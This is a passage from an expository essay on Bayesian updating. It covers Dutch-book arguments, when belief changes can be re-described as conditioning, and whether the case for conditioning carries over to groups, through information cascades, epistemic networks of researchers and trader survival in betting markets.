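One might reply that the agent knows her own credences, so it is only fair that the bookmaker knows them too. Rescorla denies that people always know their own credences. For example, a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty may convince himself that he isn't confident of it.

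Lewis's bets have a similar weakness. Suppose the strip is positive, but the half-step doctor and the bookmaker both misread it as negative, so the bookmaker doesn't offer to buy back the ticket. When someone checks the strip and settles the bets, the doctor is 0.471 ahead if the patient is sick.

But Rescorla shows how to repair these bets. After the test, the bookmaker offers to buy back the ticket for 0.466 whatever they both think the result was, but this sale also lapses if the result was really negative. If the doctor thinks it was positive, she considers 0.466 a fair price. If she thinks it was negative, she is sure the sale will lapse, so she has no objection to it. She then loses 0.063 in every case, even when they misread the strip.

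Van Fraassen's bets can't be repaired in this way. Rescorla proves that an agent who conditions and obeys the laws of probability is safe from a sure loss in all situations of this kind, even if she violates Reflection. Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument gives a good reason to condition. Even the repaired version of Lewis's argument doesn't answer the reply from Jeffrey and Demski, because the bookmaker must know beforehand which way the agent will depart from conditioning.

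### Was it conditioning after all?

A defender of Bayes' rule can re-describe fluid updates by suggesting that the agent conditioned on a richer proposition than the one we first thought of, such as "I read the proof and found it convincing".

In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when this is possible for a single change of credences. Let P be the old credences and Q the new ones. We can represent the change as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities exactly when there is some fixed number B such that, for every claim A,

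Q(A) ≤ B × P(A)

The condition is necessary because P(A and E) is never greater than P(A), so conditioning on E can multiply a credence by at most 1/P(E).

When the half-step doctor moves from 0.3 to 0.466, her credence in the disease grows by a factor of 1.55 and her credence in health shrinks, so B can be 1.55. We can represent the change with an invented event that is certain if the patient is sick and has a 49% chance of happening if the patient is healthy. Its overall probability is 0.644, or 1/1.55. Conditioning on it raises her credence in the disease to 0.466.

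If an agent considers only finitely many possibilities, the condition rules out only raising a credence from zero, as an agent does when it adds a hypothesis it had excluded. With infinitely many possibilities, the condition rules out other changes too. Suppose an agent wonders which whole number someone has in mind, and gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then changes these to 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, with each credence two thirds of the one before. The ratio of new credence to old grows by a third at each step without limit, so no B is large enough.

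Representing a whole rule is harder than representing a single change. In *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, Chauvin (2021) cites Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv's condition that the agent's present credences be a weighted average of those it might adopt next. The half-step rule meets this condition, because 0.3 lies between 0.198 and 0.466. A doctor who starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.6 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one doesn't meet it, because both new credences are above 0.3.

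Even she can pass as a Bayesian if we add an imaginary third result. Suppose she expected a positive with probability 0.2, a negative with probability 0.45, and a blank strip, which would have made her certain of health, with probability 0.35. Her average future credence in illness is then (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.45 × 0.4) + (0.35 × 0) = 0.3. If the test never gives a blank strip, we have described her as a Bayesian only by attributing to her a strange belief about the test.

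Chauvin asks a stricter question about agents that repeatedly get the same kinds of evidence. Could we turn such an agent into a Bayesian by relabelling its beliefs, while each kind of evidence keeps the same meaning throughout? Relabelling works for a woman who describes the risk of a flood as "small", "some" or "real", and whose statements move up and down with the rain as suitable probabilities would. But it fails for a man who calls the risk "high" after any wet month and "low" after any dry one, because a second wet month leaves his belief unchanged when it should make a Bayesian more confident than the first did.

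Apart from some technical conditions, Chauvin finds three requirements for such a relabelling. The order of the evidence must not matter, the same evidence must never turn two different beliefs into the same one, and repeating a piece of evidence must never return the agent to an earlier belief. The half-step rule fails the first requirement. If the doctor applies it to a positive result and then a negative one, she ends up at 0.322, but in the reverse order she ends up at 0.348. Conditioning returns her to 0.3 in either order. So does tempering with a fixed power, which can meet Chauvin's requirements.

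We could still describe the repeated half-step rule as conditioning if we let the meaning of the second result depend on the first, as Shmaya and Yariv's condition allows. But each extra freedom of this kind makes the description less informative. Even the change caused by Demski's pill, which rearranges a person's beliefs arbitrarily, meets Diaconis and Zabell's condition, as long as the pill raises no credence from zero and the person considers only finitely many possibilities. If every such change counts as conditioning, the advice to condition rules out almost nothing.

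A re-description is more than a label if the agent had the richer prior before the evidence arrived, and we can sometimes check this from her bets. The stubborn doctor and the one who suspects a faulty batch both give the disease a probability of 0.466 after a positive result. Before the test, the stubborn doctor would pay 0.632 for a ticket on the disease that lapses if the result is negative. The suspicious doctor would pay only 0.466, so Lewis's bookmaker can't exploit her. He can still exploit the stubborn doctor even if we invent an event for her to have conditioned on, because her earlier price shows that she didn't have the richer prior before the test.

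A truly fluid update may have no earlier price to check. Someone who has just changed her mind about a difficult proof can always find likelihoods that turn her old credence into her new one, but she needs to know the new credence to calculate them. Describing the change as conditioning therefore can't help her decide what to believe about the proof.

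## Do the reasons carry over to groups and markets?

People learn from one another as well as from the tests, coins and calculations discussed so far. What one person does with her evidence becomes evidence for the next, which makes conditioning harder. It can also mean that what is best for each person is not best for the group.

### Learning from colleagues' opinions

Suppose two colleagues tell the doctor they think her patient has the disease. If each ran the disease test separately and got a positive result, she should multiply her odds by four twice, which takes her credence from 0.3 to 0.873. If both are relying on the same positive result, she should multiply by four only once, which gives 0.632. To condition, she has to know where their opinions came from, including whether they came partly from her.

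*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies how hard it is for people to update by Bayes' rule on each other's opinions. In its model, each person gets one private signal and then announces, round after round, which of two hypotheses she thinks is more likely. She hears only her neighbours in a network. If signals have two possible values, the first announcements reveal what her neighbours saw, so she only has to combine their evidence with her own. After that, a neighbour who changes her mind has learned something from people the listener may not hear. The listener must then work out which combinations of private signals fit all the announcements she has heard.

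Hązła and colleagues prove that conditioning on colleagues' announced opinions is NP-hard by the third announcement. Approximating the result is no easier, because it can be just as hard to tell which of two hypotheses the evidence makes almost certain. The proof concerns the worst case, and they give a fast method for some simply structured networks. But an agent who can easily condition on her own data may be unable to condition on her colleagues' opinions, so the difficulty of the calculation is a stronger reason for using another rule in a group than it is alone.

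People seem to use simpler rules than Bayes' rule. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reports two experiments in which many subjects just adopted the majority view among their neighbours, especially when they knew little about the network.

### Averaging

*Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) examines a rule that needs almost no computation. Each person conditions on her own new signal, then takes a weighted average of the result and her neighbours' latest credences. If the doctor gives half the weight to a colleague whose credence is still 0.3, a positive test moves her own credence to 0.466, the same value the half-step rule gave.

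They prove that everyone eventually becomes certain of the truth, with probability 1, under four conditions:

- Information can travel, directly or through others, from any person to any other.
- Everyone gives some weight to her own signals.
- At least one person starts with a positive credence in the truth.
- For every false hypothesis, at least one person gets signals that would tell it apart from the truth in the long run.

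The proof first shows that each person's predictions of her own signals become correct, so she must have almost no credence left in any hypothesis that her signals can refute. But she keeps mixing in her neighbours' credences, so hers can stay near zero only if theirs do too. Everyone therefore eventually rules out any hypothesis that one person's signals can refute.

The third condition is weaker than it would be for people who update by conditioning. Someone who gives the truth a credence of zero can gain a positive credence in it from a neighbour, whereas conditioning would keep her at zero. A misspecified prior therefore does less harm in such a group, provided at least one member gives the truth some credence.

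The first condition matters because averaging gives weight to people who know nothing. Suppose a person gives half the weight to someone whose credence stays at 0.5 because he has no evidence and listens to nobody. If she ignored him, one signal would make her certain of the truth. Because she averages, her credence in the truth is 0.75 after every round.

Jadbabaie and colleagues make no claim about speed, and learning can be very slow even when all four conditions hold. Suppose the doctor and a colleague each give the other's credence half the weight, and only she can test the patient, who is sick. If she conditioned on her own results alone, her credence in "healthy" would shrink by about 56% per test, on a long-run geometric average. With averaging, both credences shrink by only about 5% per test. The colleague learns something he couldn't have found out alone, but the doctor would learn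 much faster if she ignored him.

Averaging also handles a single round of evidence badly. Suppose Alice and Carol both talk to Bob but not to each other, and each person repeatedly adopts the equal average of their own credence and those they hear. They end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting credences, with a weight of 3/7 on Bob's and 2/7 on each of the others, even if all three were equally well informed. If new signals keep arriving, the advantage of Bob's starting credence eventually disappears.

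Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015), in *Foundations of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, suppose that people depart from Bayes' rule only by treating their neighbours' current credences as a summary of everything those neighbours know. Such people should combine the logarithms of the odds instead of the credences, which stays closer to conditioning. With equal weights, credences of 0.5 and 0.99 then combine to 0.909, compared with an ordinary average of 0.745.

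### Mistakes that cancel out

A group can also remove a reason for departing from Bayes' rule. The doctor who mixed up 30% of her test results did worse by trying to condition than by ignoring the test, because her error rate was above 1/6. Several doctors with the same error rate could instead read the strip independently and go with the majority.

| Doctors reading the strip | Chance that the majority is wrong | Value of treating if the majority reads "positive" |
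|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.53 |

With five readers, acting on the result becomes worthwhile again. Doubts about one's own reliability therefore matter less in a group, but only if people make their mistakes independently. Ten more readers won't help if the strip is smudged and misleads everyone, and they won't help much if each reader hears the others' readings before giving their own.

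### Following the crowd

Suppose 100 people guess in turn which of two equally likely answers is right. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and hears all the earlier guesses. She conditions on everything she knows and names the more likely answer. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own signal.

The first person names the answer her signal favours. The second does the same, because a signal that contradicts the first guess leaves her evidence balanced. If the first two agree, the third person should join them even if her own signal disagrees, since two signals against one make her 70% sure that they are right. Her guess then reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person is in the same position, as is everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the next pair starts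 afresh.

Two signals are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and in disagreement with probability 0.42. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.58, about 16%. Nobody has reasoned badly, and the 100 signals together would almost certainly have given the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a complete blockage of learning.

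If everyone follows only her own signal, each person is right just 70% of the time, but an observer who sees the guesses can do better by going with the majority. The majority is right 92% of the time after 11 guesses and 97% after 21.

People can get most of both benefits by giving their own signals too much weight, which is a non-Bayesian update. If each person counts her signal several times when she weighs it against the earlier guesses, copying starts only when one answer has a larger lead.

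| Times each person counts her own signal | Lead at which copying starts | Chance of settling on the wrong answer | Expected right guesses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conditioning) | 2 | 15.5% | 84 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.3% | 91 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.3% | 94 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.4% | 95 |

Before the people know their places in the line, each would rather that everyone counted their own signal four times than that everyone conditioned. But each would like it even better if she alone conditioned while the others followed that rule. Suppose the guesses so far favour one answer by three, and her signal favours the other. Conditioning makes her 84% sure that the crowd is right, but the group's rule requires her to name the other answer. The group therefore has a reason to depart from conditioning that its individual members don't have.

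Even the group doesn't need distorted beliefs if its members can share more than their guesses. They could condition privately and announce their signals, or announce exact credences from which the others can work out the signals. Someone who cared about everyone's results would be willing to do this. Cascades also depend on private signals being limited in strength. If some people get signals strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier guesses, the group eventually finds the right answer.

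In experiments that Zollman surveys, groups mostly behave as the theory predicts, but individuals don't. Some follow their own signals against the crowd, which helps those who guess after them. But subjects fail to discount the guesses of people who were probably copying others, which makes cascades worse.

### Scientists who share everything

Unlike people in a cascade, who receive evidence whatever they believe, scientists choose what to test. A community that comes to doubt an idea may therefore stop collecting evidence about it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. An old treatment is well understood, and a new one may be better or worse. The researchers' credences that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66.

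The last two researchers think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it. It is in fact better, but both get mildly unfavourable results, each 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. All four condition on both results, and their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is worth testing, so they get no further evidence that could change their minds. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have been 0.56 and she would have continued testing.

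Zollman simulated larger communities of this kind. Researchers started with random credences, tested whichever treatment they thought better, and conditioned on their own and their neighbours' results. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the new treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure it was better. He compared three networks: a cycle, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours; a wheel, which adds one researcher connected to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. In a rerun with ten researchers, the success rate was about 97% for the cycle and 89% for the complete network.

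Good's theorem does not carry over to groups. Each researcher expects another free result to help her choose between treatments, but sharing all the results can leave the community worse off, because each researcher's choice also determines what her colleagues learn.

The advantage of sharing less depends heavily on the treatments' success rates, the number of trials and the size of the group. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied all three. In the original simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds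 on average, while the cycle always succeeded but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, either because the treatments are similarly effective, the group is small, or each round yields little data. They also point out that withholding data is odd just when data are scarce. Researchers could instead require more evidence before they drop a treatment, or keep testing both treatments.

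Stubbornness could have the same effect. If the most optimistic of the four researchers had moved only half as far as conditioning required, she would have been at 0.56 after seeing both results and would have kept testing. Zollman's survey cites work in which confirmation bias helps a community in this way. But Zollman found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009) that limited communication and extreme starting beliefs, though each is useful alone, can stop a community from ever agreeing when they are combined.

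As with the cascade, the researcher could get the benefit without distorting her credence. She could accept that the new treatment has only a 46% chance of being better, and test it anyway because of what everyone might learn. She has less incentive to do this than the group would like, because she has to use a treatment that is probably worse while her colleagues share the benefit.

What people share matters as well as how much. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between two theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid gets lighter, because it releases a substance, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier. Eight agents saw evidence about gas uptake, on which the two theories roughly agree, and eight saw the solid gain mass. When the agents shared only what each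 theory led them to expect, the first group came to favour phlogiston and the second oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The agents' updating wasn't fully Bayesian, since their beliefs partly returned to fixed starting assumptions after each observation.

### Which traders survive?

The people in the line and Zollman's researchers got their information for free. In a market, however, people bet against each other, and someone who departs from conditioning may lose her money to those who don't.

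Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, ask which traders keep a share of the wealth in the long run. They find that in a complete market, where people can bet on every possible event, this depends entirely on the traders' beliefs and how much they value the future. Other things being equal, the market favours traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose priors don't rule out the truth.

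For example, suppose that before each flip of a coin, every trader divides all her wealth between bets on heads and tails in proportion to her credences. This maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. After the flip, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. A trader's share of the total wealth therefore changes in the same way as the credence in a hypothesis under Bayes' rule.

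The rule that helped the people in the line does badly in a market. Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on questions with two equally likely answers, using a public signal that is right 70% of the time. One updates by Bayes' rule. The other counts each signal four times, and so is 97% sure of the answer it indicates. In the long run, the second trader's wealth shrinks relative to the first's by about 36% per bet.

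But conditioning doesn't protect a trader whose prior excludes the truth. Suppose the agent who is certain that a fair coin's chance of heads is 1/3 or 2/3 bets against a trader who ignores the evidence and always gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 1,000 flips with 516 heads, the trader who never learns is about 10^21 times richer than the agent. If the coin's chance of heads is instead 2/3 and it lands heads 667 times, the agent, who conditions, is more than 10^24 times richer.

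Blume and Easley find that, among traders who update by Bayes' rule and don't rule out the truth, the market favours those who consider fewer possibilities. Suppose one trader is sure that a coin is fair, and another begins with equal credence in every chance of heads from 0 to 1. After 10,000 flips, half of them heads, their predictions are almost identical, but the second trader is 80 times poorer because she lost money while learning. An agent who cares about her share of the wealth therefore has reason to want a narrow prior, if she can be sure that it includes the truth.

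A market can also be misspecified as a whole. If one trader is sure that the chance of heads is 1/3 and another is sure that it is 2/3, the price of a bet on heads is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. This price behaves exactly like the prediction of the agent with two hypotheses, and it never settles if the coin is fair. A third trader who believes that the coin is fair can make the price settle even if she starts with only 1% of the wealth, just as the agent could make its prediction settle by giving that hypothesis a small credence.

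A trader with accurate beliefs can still lose her share of the wealth if she spends too much. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gains about 6% per flip, in the long run, on a rival who is sure that the chance of heads is 2/3. If she spends slightly more than 6% of her wealth after each flip and her rival spends nothing, her share will eventually shrink toward zero. In a later paper, Blume and Easley add that their earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

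Blume and Easley's result can fail in an incomplete market, where people can't bet on everything. Long-run survival may then depend on what traders want as well as on what they believe. Suppose two workers each have a 10% chance of losing their jobs and can prepare only by saving. One has the right credence, while the other thinks the chance is 50% and so saves much more. The pessimist will probably end up richer, and the accurate worker can't profit from the pessimist's mistake because nobody offers bets on who will lose a job.
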